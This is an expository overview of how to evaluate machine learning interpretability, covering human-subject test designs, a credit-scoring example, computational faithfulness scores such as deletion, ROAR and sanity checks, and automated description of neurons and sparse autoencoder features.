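# How to test whether people understand a machine learning model, and what happens as models grow more complex

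## What it means to understand a model, and three kinds of test

A machine learning model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure has fitted to past examples. A lender's model might take an applicant's debts and payment history and return a score for how likely the applicant is to repay. No programmer wrote the rule that produces the score. Sometimes the rule is short enough to print on a card. In a large neural network, which is made of many simple connected units, the rule is spread across millions or billions of parameters, and the engineers who trained the network usually cannot say why a given input led to a given output.

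Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand what a model does, or why it gave a particular output. An explanation is anything shown to a person to help them understand a model, such as highlighted inputs, rules, a paragraph of text, or the model itself if it is small enough. Researchers have used both words loosely. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many researchers simply declare their models interpretable, and that the word covers several distinct ideas. This matters for evaluation because nobody can test a claim until its author has said what would count against it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to present things to people in terms they can understand, but this definition doesn't specify how to test whether they do understand.

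### Models built to be read, and explanations added later

An engineer who wants people to understand a model can build one they can read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree. Alternatively, the engineer can train whatever model predicts best and add a post-hoc explanation, made after training for a model that was not built to be read. One common type, feature attribution, scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Another, the counterfactual explanation, gives a small change to the input that would have altered the output. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) follows the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in reserving "interpretable" for models that people can read and "explainable" for black boxes with explanations added. Many authors use the two words interchangeably.

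A post-hoc explanation can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what actually drives the model, or the reader can misread it. A model that serves as its own explanation is faithful by construction, but readers can still misread it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, nine of whom worked only with readable models. None of the nine had used a quantitative metric to check whether their explanations were correct, which makes sense, since they had no gap between explanation and model to measure. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer readable models where they are feasible, but nobody knows how to build a readable large language model.

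Lipton argued that linear models and decision trees are not always easier to understand than neural networks. His strictest notion of a transparent model is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the output. By that standard, a linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also described a weaker notion, decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. Those meanings can be misleading. For example, in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity as inputs.

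Practice now partly reflects this argument. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable model types, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Any such limit is a guess about what readers can follow until someone tests it with them.

Trees also show that a person can understand part of a model. A balanced tree with about a thousand nodes classifies a case in about ten steps, so a patient reader can trace why one applicant got a particular result without understanding the whole tree. Understanding a single decision is called local understanding, and understanding how the model behaves in general is called global understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that someone who must justify a particular decision needs local understanding, while someone looking for bias or scientific patterns needs global understanding. People easily confuse the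 two, as the credit example below shows.

### When anyone needs to understand the model

Most software works without its users understanding it, so an evaluator should ask why understanding is needed. Doshi-Velez and Kim answer that the need arises when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. If engineers could express everything they want from a system as quantities to optimise, they would only need to measure those quantities. An explanation is useful when the measurements leave out something that matters, because it may let a person notice the omission.

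Incompleteness in this sense differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain and reason from there. An incomplete problem contains a bias whose size nobody knows. Their examples are these:

- **Safety.** Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so testing never covers them all.
- **Ethics.** A lender may want a fair model, yet its idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or the data may contain a bias that nobody thought to look for.
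- **Science.** The goal is knowledge, and no one has a complete formula for what counts as knowledge.
- **Mismatched objectives.** A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will keep taking the drugs.

They add trade-offs between well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, where we may not know exactly how much of one must be given up to gain more of the other.

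Lipton retells a case in which researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the records, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients would have received less of the treatment that was keeping them alive. Testing the model's accuracy on past records would not have revealed this problem, because it would arise only once people acted on the predictions.

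Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that explanation is unnecessary when unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it even though it is imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance is a high-stakes task, so high stakes alone do not make explanation necessary. People will differ in their judgement of how much validation is enough.

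The argument shows where an explanation could help, but not whether a given explanation does. A doctor could look at a chart of the pneumonia model and miss the line about asthma. So the evaluator has to name the gap first, and then test whether people who see the explanation can detect it.

### Three levels of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible tests by how much of the real situation they keep.

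An application-grounded test has real users do the real task. If a hospital plans to give doctors a diagnosis system that explains its output, researchers have doctors make diagnoses with it and measure whether they find more errors or diagnose better. Researchers can shorten the task or use only part of it so that more experts agree to take part. This level of testing gives the strongest evidence because it measures whether the system serves its purpose. It is also the most expensive, since it needs careful design and takes up trained people's time, and the results may not carry over to another hospital or task.

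Human-grounded tests use real people but simplify the task. The subjects can be laypeople, so experimenters can recruit many more of them for less money and can isolate general questions, such as which form of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure. Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite an experiment in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose the better of two text classifiers based on their explanations. But the simplification may remove whatever made the real task hard, or the subjects may differ from the eventual users in ways that matter, such as expertise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, warns that an explanation clear to specialists in that research may be opaque to experts in the field where the model is used, and vice versa.

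A functionally-grounded test involves no human participants. The researcher computes a proxy score, a number that stands in for an explanation's quality. In one such test of feature attribution, researchers masked the parts of handwritten-digit images that each method had marked as important and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. These tests are cheap and repeatable, and they need no approval from an ethics board. They also guard against bias in casual human judgement. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of proxy scores, points out that developers who inspect their own explanations tend to see what they hoped to see.

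A proxy score alone can't show that people understand a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore considered functionally-grounded tests, which rely on such proxies, most appropriate once someone has validated the class of model, or the proxy, with people. A researcher who makes small decision trees more accurate can rely on earlier experiments in which people read such trees successfully. Claiming that an explanation is better because it is sparser requires evidence that sparsity helps readers. They allowed exceptions for methods still too immature to try on people and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

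Researchers have largely ignored this condition. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that researchers optimise scores such as faithfulness without checking whether they correspond to usefulness in any application. They propose treating properties like sparsity and stability as hypotheses to be tested separately for each task. A later section examines the evidence on whether the common scores track human understanding.

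Doshi-Velez and Kim also hoped to connect the levels. They imagined a large grid with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell records how well people did at that task with that method. Statistical analysis could then show which tasks resemble each other, so that a simple experiment on one task could help researchers predict results on similar ones. Filling every cell would require a proper experiment, which is a serious objection. In the meantime, they guessed at what makes tasks alike: whether the user needs local or global understanding, which part of the problem is incomplete and how badly, how much time the user has, and what the user already knows. A nurse at a bedside and a moderator judging an abusive post may need similar explanations, because both must decide one case quickly.

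### What to vary and what to measure

Two tests are common at the human-grounded level. In forward simulation, a subject predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, a subject sees one input and its output, then predicts what the model will do when the experimenter changes the input. In both tests, the right answer is what the model outputs, even if the model is wrong, so a subject passes by correctly predicting that the model will turn down a good borrower.

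The version of counterfactual simulation now in use comes from Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted subjects to say what must change in an input to produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal supplied the edited input and asked subjects to predict the model's output, because creative answers are harder to collect in large numbers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still uses this version with explanations of language models.

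Prediction is only one sign of understanding. More generally, researchers cannot set or measure a model's interpretability directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) treats it as a latent property that connects factors an experimenter can manipulate to outcomes they can measure. The factors include the number of inputs and the visibility of the model's internals. The outcomes include how well people predict the model's output or catch its mistakes.

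In their experiment, subjects estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two or eight inputs, and they saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Another group had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference between those groups had to come from how the model was presented. The two-input model with visible coefficients was the easiest to predict, but seeing a model's coefficients could make people worse at correcting its serious mistakes.

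An evaluator who measures a single outcome will therefore learn about that outcome and perhaps little else. The main outcomes to measure are how well people can predict the model's output, verify that a given output follows from the explanation, find errors, state the model's rule in their own words, and make good decisions with the model's help. Trust is different from understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of 97 studies with human subjects, lists both, alongside usability and the joint performance of person and machine. People's trust can rise while their understanding stays the same, which is harmful if the model is bad.

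Every outcome needs a baseline. The essential one is the same task with no explanation, because people can often guess a good deal about a model from a few examples of its behaviour. Without this comparison, researchers would attribute those correct guesses to the explanation. For real applications, Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations written by people. If a paragraph from an experienced colleague helps users more than the algorithm's output does, the algorithm needs improvement.

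The choice of purpose and user comes before all the others, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) builds this order into its evaluation framework. The table covers some common purposes.

| Purpose | User and available time | Outcome to measure | Level of test | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest or change one decision | The person affected; minutes | Predicting which changes alter the output | Human-grounded, with people like those affected | The bare decision; a letter written by a member of staff |
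| Check recommendations case by case | A professional; minutes per case | Quality of final decisions; wrong recommendations caught | Application-grounded | The professional alone; the model without explanation; a colleague's note |
| Audit a whole model | A regulator or auditor; hours or days | Stating the rule; finding a known fault | Application-grounded, or a shortened version with experts | Inputs and outputs only; a written report by a person who knows the model |
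| Debug a model | A developer; hours | Causes of errors found, and time taken | Application-grounded | Usual tools without explanation; a colleague's diagnosis |
| Learn about the world | A scientist; hours or days | Stating a pattern that holds in new data | Application-grounded | The data without explanation; an expert's own account |
| Compare many early methods | No user yet | A proxy score already validated with people | Functionally-grounded | Existing methods; in the earlier validation, no explanation and a person's explanation |

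### One credit model and three readers

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a neural network. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM Research, uses a loan application example to show that people who deal with the same model need different explanations of it. Each of them also needs a different test of understanding.

An applicant whom the lender has refused wants to know the main reasons and what she could change. She needs an explanation of her own case, and the law may entitle her to one. *Model Interpretation and Explainability* (2024) describes the "reason codes" that American banks derive from their scoring models to explain refusals. European rules are more complicated. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act does not cover credit scoring. Data protection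 law can cover it, even where an outside agency computes the score, provided the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The consumer credit directive sets a lower threshold.

A sensible test gives applicants an explanation and asks what would happen if some item in the file changed. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) came close to this in *Explanation Navigator*. They trained a small neural network on real credit data, presented it as a model for credit-limit increases, and interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. All nine could pick out which items had counted most from a feature attribution. But four also thought a negative contribution showed how changing the item would move the score. One reasoned that the values must be low and "we need to increase them". The chart showed only the contribution of the present value, and a higher value might have made the score worse.

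The interviewees also saw curves showing how one applicant's score would change as each item varied. All nine assumed that the same trends held for other applicants, so they treated local understanding as global, which nothing in the curves justified.

Xuan and colleagues tested 316 people online, using a design that other evaluators could copy. Every question offered the answer "cannot tell from this explanation", which was correct for six of the ten questions. People who saw only a feature attribution chart and a short note on what it meant got 67.6% right on the questions that could be answered from the chart. They got 49.3% right over all ten questions, which implies about 37% on the other six. A separate group got 76.0% right overall after practising with a chatbot that pointed out what the chart did not show and supplied a suitable second explanation. The experiment measured whether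 people understood the explanation, not whether they understood the model. Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much better people did with the chart than they would have done by guessing without one.

The loan officer, by contrast, sees a recommendation for each file and has a few minutes to decide whether to follow it. Arya and colleagues suggest showing him similar past applicants whom the bank approved. The experimenter should measure the quality of his decisions, above all how often he overrules the model when it is wrong and follows it when it is right. This requires files for which the correct decision is known. The lender knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, so the test files will contain few of the good borrowers it wrongly refused, and the experimenter should report this limitation.

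Some studies of loan decisions measure which explanations people prefer, which is easier than measuring understanding. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), loan professionals chose between two explanations of the same file, and prospective applicants compared messages meant for consumers. The loan task in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) is closer to a loan officer's work, because participants first judge an applicant from a profile of 11 items and commit to an answer. An experimenter can then see whether later advice and explanation moved the decision in the right direction.

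A regulator wants to know whether the model as a whole complies with the law, cares little about any single file, and may have only days to find out. Many local explanations will be of little use to her, for the reason the nine interviewees illustrate. A short general summary may not help her much either. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), an economic analysis of this situation, compares a summary of whatever best describes the credit score on average with one aimed at the regulator's specific concern, and finds that the targeted summary gives better results for both the regulator and the lender.

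An experimenter could test the regulator's explanation by training a version of the model with a deliberate fault, such as a hidden dependence on an applicant's neighbourhood, and asking experienced auditors to find it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends a similar exercise, in which people look for the cause of errors with and without an explanation while the experimenter records their accuracy and the time they take. The natural baseline is a group of auditors who can query the model freely but get no explanation.

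An explanation that works for one reader can even cause trouble for another. Lipton notes that an applicant can improve her debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while her spending stays the same. An explanation that taught her this would fully pass the applicant's test, but it would make the score worse at predicting who repays.

### How often researchers test people

Very few papers on explainable AI report any test with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers with terms for explainable or interpretable AI in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained terms suggesting human evaluation, such as "user interview" or "human feedback". Three people scored each of the 253 and set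 aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 contained a human study, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

That percentage is best read as a minimum, because the search missed user studies that papers described in terms it didn't cover or mentioned only in the body of the text. It also left out workshop papers and papers not in English, and the 18,254 papers include scientific work that uses explanations for discovery and may not need a user study. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that such a search is imprecise, but argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%.

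Counts from narrower samples are higher. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three major machine learning conferences. They checked a small sample of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. By this count, 11% of the papers included a user study and 56% reported some test of faithfulness. At two 2025 conferences, one on computer vision and one on language processing, the share with user studies was between 19% and 20%. For leading conferences in the field, the share is probably between a tenth and a fifth.

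The studies are often weak. Among the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not state how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many recruited college students to judge tools meant for pilots, doctors or security analysts. Many asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an alternative that had obvious flaws, such as grammatical errors. Researchers can learn almost nothing from such answers about whether anyone could predict the model, catch its errors or make better decisions with it.

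Of the 34 practitioners in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey who had used post-hoc explanation methods, four had run a user study to check whether the explanations were correct, and 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

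## Scoring explanations by computation alone

Most tests in explainability papers involve no people. A feature attribution gives each input a number, and a proxy score grades those numbers, but nobody has the right answers to grade them against. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly, mostly by changing the input and checking whether the output changes as the attribution implies.

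In the formulas below, x is the input, s(x) is the output being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class, and φ is the list of attributions, with one number φᵢ for each input feature.

### Deletion and insertion

The most common scores come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, a paper that also introduced a way of finding important pixels by hiding random parts of an image. To compute the deletion score:

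1. Rank the pixels from most to least important, according to the explanation.
2. Record the model's probability for the class it predicted.
3. Set the next few pixels in the ranking to zero and record the probability again.
4. Repeat until the image is blank, then take the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed.

If h₀, h₁, …, hₙ are the outputs after n equal steps, the area is

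deletion = (1/n) × Σ (hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ)/2, summed from i = 1 to n.

A good explanation makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the deletion curve is better. Insertion starts from a blurred copy and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. In an example from *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross means roughly that the model stops recognising the bird once 27% of the pixels are removed. This interpretation is exact only if the probability stays at 1 until that point and then drops immediately to 0.

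For example, a model might compute f = 3a + 2b + c, with every input equal to 1 and removal setting an input to 0. Removing the inputs in the order a, b, c gives outputs of 6, 3, 1 and 0. The average heights of the three steps are 4.5, 2 and 0.5, which have a mean of 7/3, and dividing by the starting output of 6 gives a normalised area of 0.39. The reverse order gives outputs of 6, 5, 3 and 0, and an area of 0.61. A random order would score 0.5 on average, which is the mean area over all six possible orders.

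Changing only the replacement value can reverse which ranking looks better. If a is almost always 1 in the data, b and c average 0, and the evaluator replaces each removed input with its average, removing a no longer changes the output. The order a, b, c now gives 6, 6, 4 and 3, with an area of 0.81, while c, b, a gives 6, 5, 3 and 3, with an area of 0.69, so c, b, a now looks better. Neither result is a mistake, because the score reflects how much each input adds to the total when the replacement is zero, and what sets this case apart from a typical one when the replacement is the average.

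The choice is harder with images. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided a plain background for insertion because the outline of a restored patch can mislead the classifier, which may mistake an oval patch for a balloon. They avoided blurring for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. One variant that *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) describes blurs the starting image in segments, each with its own noise. Because researchers make different choices, insertion scores from two papers may not be comparable.

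Normalising can also fail. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) compared models that detect whether a driver's eyes are open. It used a version of insertion that divides by the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the starting canvas. When that difference is too small, the score is undefined. Only 49 of 500 images gave a valid score for all six models.

Deletion uses only the order of the attributions, so in the small model the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 4, 2, 1 get the same score. Infidelity tests the sizes as well. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods and their assumptions, define it as

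infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²,

where I is a random change subtracted from the input and φ·I is the drop in output that the attribution predicts. If I removes one of the three inputs at random, the attributions 3, 2, 1 have an infidelity of 0, and 4, 2, 1 have an infidelity of 1/3. The result again depends on the evaluator's choice of changes: small random noise and outright removal amount to different tests.

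### Removing features and retraining

A photograph with most of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything the model saw in training. If the model's output falls, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliarity of the image. Hooker and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliarity of the images rather than from missing information.

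Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator replaces the top t% of pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. The useful quantity is a difference:

ROAR advantage at t = accuracy after random removal − accuracy after removing the explanation's top t%.

A positive number means that the explanation found informative pixels better than guessing would. Hooker and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that deliberately put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked reasonably good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

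On real images, ROAR involved training five networks for every method, dataset and level of removal, so it takes a lot of computation. Several popular methods, including plain gradients (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel), did no better than random. This result was influential, but ROAR has problems. The explanation describes the original network, while ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained one. If two features carry the same information, removing one may leave accuracy unchanged, even when the original model relied on it heavily.

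The shape of the removed region can also reveal the correct label. If an explanation marks exactly the pixels of a handwritten 7, removing them leaves a hole in the shape of a 7, and the retrained network can classify the image from the hole's shape. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) showed that this leakage is significant for popular methods on real data, and proposed ROAD, which fills the holes with noisy estimates of the missing pixels.

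ROAR and ROAD share a more basic fault. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023; new version presented at a 2026 workshop) blurred finished attribution maps. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about it. Yet one standard blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. This is probably because the pixels removed using a blurred map form solid patches, and removing patches destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed.

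Song and colleagues also use a two-input case to show that ROAR is flawed in principle, because it rewards explanations for finding inputs that are informative in the data, even if the model doesn't use them. Each input is a coin flip, and the correct label always equals the first. One explanation names whichever input the model is using. When that is the second input, the explanation gets a low score, because a new model can still learn the label from the first. Another explanation names the first input for every model. It provides no information about the model, but it gets a perfect score because removing the first input removes all information about the label.

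### Comparing with a known answer

If the evaluator knows where the important features are, scoring is simple. The pointing game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the correct region:

pointing accuracy = hits / (hits + misses).

Intersection over union compares the whole marked area with the correct one:

IoU = size of the overlap / size of the two areas combined.

If an explanation marks ten pixels, the correct region has ten, and they share five, the IoU is 5/15, or 0.33.

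The weakness of this score is its definition of the "correct" region, which in photographs is usually a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may identify a car partly from the road beneath it. An accurate explanation would then highlight the road and lose points. In such cases the score measures agreement with people, which researchers call plausibility, rather than faithfulness.

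Synthetic data helps because the designer decides which features determine the label. But *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can reach high accuracy without using the features the designer intended, so the designer's answer may be wrong for that model. One solution, which Sarpong and Commey describe for text, is to plant a shortcut. The experimenter adds a word to the training data that gives away the label, then verifies that the trained model uses it. Because the model is known to use the word, checking whether the explanation ranks it near the top is a test of faithfulness.

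Simple models with known behaviour can serve the same purpose. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides unit tests for attribution methods, on the grounds that most scores allow only a rough comparison of methods when there is no known answer.

### Stability and size

Two further scores describe the explanation without testing whether it is right. Maximum sensitivity measures how far the attributions can move when the input changes slightly:

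sensitivity = the largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y within distance r of x.

A high sensitivity score can reveal a real fault. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks that alter an image imperceptibly and leave the prediction almost unchanged but transform the attribution map. A low score is weaker evidence, because an explanation that gives the same numbers for every input is perfectly stable. Such an explanation can be correct for f = 3a + 2b + c, but a faithful explanation of a lending model that switches rules at a certain income has to change at that income.

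Some methods also give different results from run to run because they sample at random. *Beyond aggregate scores* checks for this by repeating the explanation with three separate sets of 2,048 random masks and reporting the average and worst agreement.

Size can be a plain count of the inputs whose attribution exceeds some threshold. A measure of concentration is

share of the top k = sum of the k largest |φᵢ| / sum of all |φᵢ|.

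For the attributions 3, 2 and 1, the count is three and the top input accounts for half the total. An explanation that names a single irrelevant input would score better on both measures, so size is worth reporting only alongside a test of faithfulness.

### Explanations that ignore the model

A saliency map is an attribution drawn over an image. An edge detector, which uses no model, can produce much the same picture as a saliency map that looks convincing because it traces the outline of a bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests for this problem.

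The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map each time. A map that depends on what the model has learned should change. The second test trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which locates important regions using the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels, failed because its maps barely changed however many layers were randomised. For integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the result depended on how similarity was measured. The bird remained visible after several blocks of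 layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar, but the ranking by signed attribution lost all resemblance to the original almost at once. The method multiplies its result by the input, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the weights are.

The replies weakened the conclusions about particular methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave gradients unmodified respond to randomisation, but found that results also depend on how the experimenter randomises the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that results depend on the images too, because maps from almost any network may highlight the same object when each image contains only one. The paper therefore used images with several objects and trained different networks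 to classify different ones, so that a correct map had to change with the task. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this test, which gave no reason to prefer either.

Randomisation is still worth running because it takes little compute and can expose a map that only reproduces the image. But a map may fail because of the images chosen for the test, and passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, not that it is accurate.

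### Scores that rank explanations in opposite orders

Two scores common in work on text ask what happens when the evaluator removes a selected set of words R, or keeps nothing else:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R), where higher is better;

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R), where lower is better.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour different explanations. Suppose a model outputs 1 when b and c are both present, 0.6 when a is present without that pair, and 0 otherwise. All three inputs are present, and one explanation names a while another names b. Keeping only a gives an output of 0.6 and keeping only b gives 0, so sufficiency favours a. Removing a leaves the output at 1, while removing b lowers it to 0.6, so comprehensiveness favours b.

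Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite rankings. Scores also disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which the method that came first on one score often came last on another.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement won't remove these conflicts, because the scores test different claims. Comprehensiveness tests whether the model relied on the chosen words, sufficiency tests whether those words were enough, and infidelity suits explanations that present their numbers as sizes of effects. The evaluator should decide what the explanation claims and choose the matching score before seeing the results.

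Their main example is the notice that an American lender must send to a refused applicant, giving the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rule mentions two acceptable comparisons, with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or with the average among all applicants. These averages act as replacement values, and, as in the three-input model, they may produce different reasons for the same refusal. The rule therefore limits which replacement values an evaluator can use, but still leaves a choice.

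### Attributions on language models

Researchers have also applied the removal tests to language models, where similar problems arise. Deleting words leaves broken sentences, so some researchers use soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favours methods that give words higher attributions overall. On film reviews, random attributions scored 0.132 for soft sufficiency and kept about 80 words on average, while DeepLIFT, an established method, scored 0.087 and kept about 20.

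Their correction raises every attribution sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of words and π is the share of words to keep. All methods then keep the same expected amount of text. On the same reviews, random attributions dropped to last place for sufficiency. The corrected scores were still not flattering to the field. Huang and Chan tested eight methods on two models, with five datasets. No method dominated on sufficiency, and most beat random attributions only when more than half the words remained. On average comprehensiveness, random attributions beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other.

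Generated text brings a further difficulty, because the model may not need the input to write it. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measured how much an output sentence changed when its supposed source was removed. The effect was limited for every method, since models can write plausible text from memory. A small change therefore doesn't prove that the explanation picked the wrong sentence.

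Deletion-type scores are still standard. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that a new method won all 40 comparisons on two datasets. But both scores in those comparisons rest on the assumption that removing important text should make the original output less probable, so the 40 wins are far from 40 independent pieces of evidence.

A more promising approach is to include removals in the model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of the evaluator's changes within a stated tolerance and the model's training covered changes of that kind. This deals with the problem that led to ROAR, and the evaluator scores the actual model instead of a retrained substitute. However, only those who train a model can meet the training condition, so the approach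 does little for an outsider studying a finished model.

### A minimum set of checks

No single score has done well enough in these tests to be used alone. Planted shortcuts give the most direct evidence, but only about the shortcut. Removal scores are usable with good controls, and better reporting is practical. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) used ROAD, removed pixels in both orders, repeated the test with three random seeds and reported localisation separately. However, small differences between seeds cannot rule out the advantage of blurred maps, because that advantage would shift every run in the same direction.

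Anyone reporting a proxy score should do at least the following:

1. State what the explanation claims about the model, and choose the main score to test that claim. Add a score from a different family and report any conflict.
2. Give the replacement value, repeat the test with another reasonable one, and say whether the ranking of methods changes.
3. Compare against random attributions. For images, include an edge detector, random rectangles and a blurred copy of each map. For text, equalise the amount that each method keeps.
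4. Deal with unfamiliar inputs by retraining, by realistic filling-in, or by using a model whose training included removals, and name the weakness of the chosen remedy.
5. Plant at least one feature with a known effect, confirm that the model uses it, and check that the explanation finds it.
6. Randomise the model's weights and compare the maps both with and without their signs, on inputs where different models ought to produce different maps.
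7. Repeat everything that involves chance, and report the spread and the number of inputs on which the score was defined.

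## Testing descriptions of a network's internal parts

The scores above apply to claims about a model's inputs. Researchers also make claims about what happens inside a network, such as "this unit responds to legal text" or "these components carry out this task", and these claims need different tests.

A neuron is a simple unit in a network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given piece of input. In a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers study internal features instead. Each feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that seems to represent one thing. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out a task together.

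A popular tool for finding internal features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a few features at a time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the basic form. If x is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder approximates it, apart from a constant, as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, each z is the strength of that feature on the current token, and almost every z is zero. Training penalises errors in rebuilding x and, in the basic version, the total size of the z values. This doesn't guarantee that a feature will mean anything to a person. With unlimited features and only one active at a time, an autoencoder could in theory rebuild x perfectly and give no insight into the network.

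### One language model describes, another predicts

An autoencoder can have millions of features, far too many for people to read, so language models now do most of the describing and the scoring. OpenAI researchers introduced the procedure for neurons in 2023:

1. Run the network over a large body of text and record where the unit is active.
2. Show a language model some passages where the unit is strongly active, and ask for a short description.
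3. Give a second language model the description and some new passages, and ask it to predict the unit's activation on every token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(pₜ − p̄)²],

where aₜ is the real activation on token t, pₜ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A perfect match scores 1 and unrelated numbers score about 0. Only the pattern counts, so predictions that are all ten times too large still score 1. Researchers call this simulation scoring, but it differs from forward simulation, where the subject predicts the output of the whole model.

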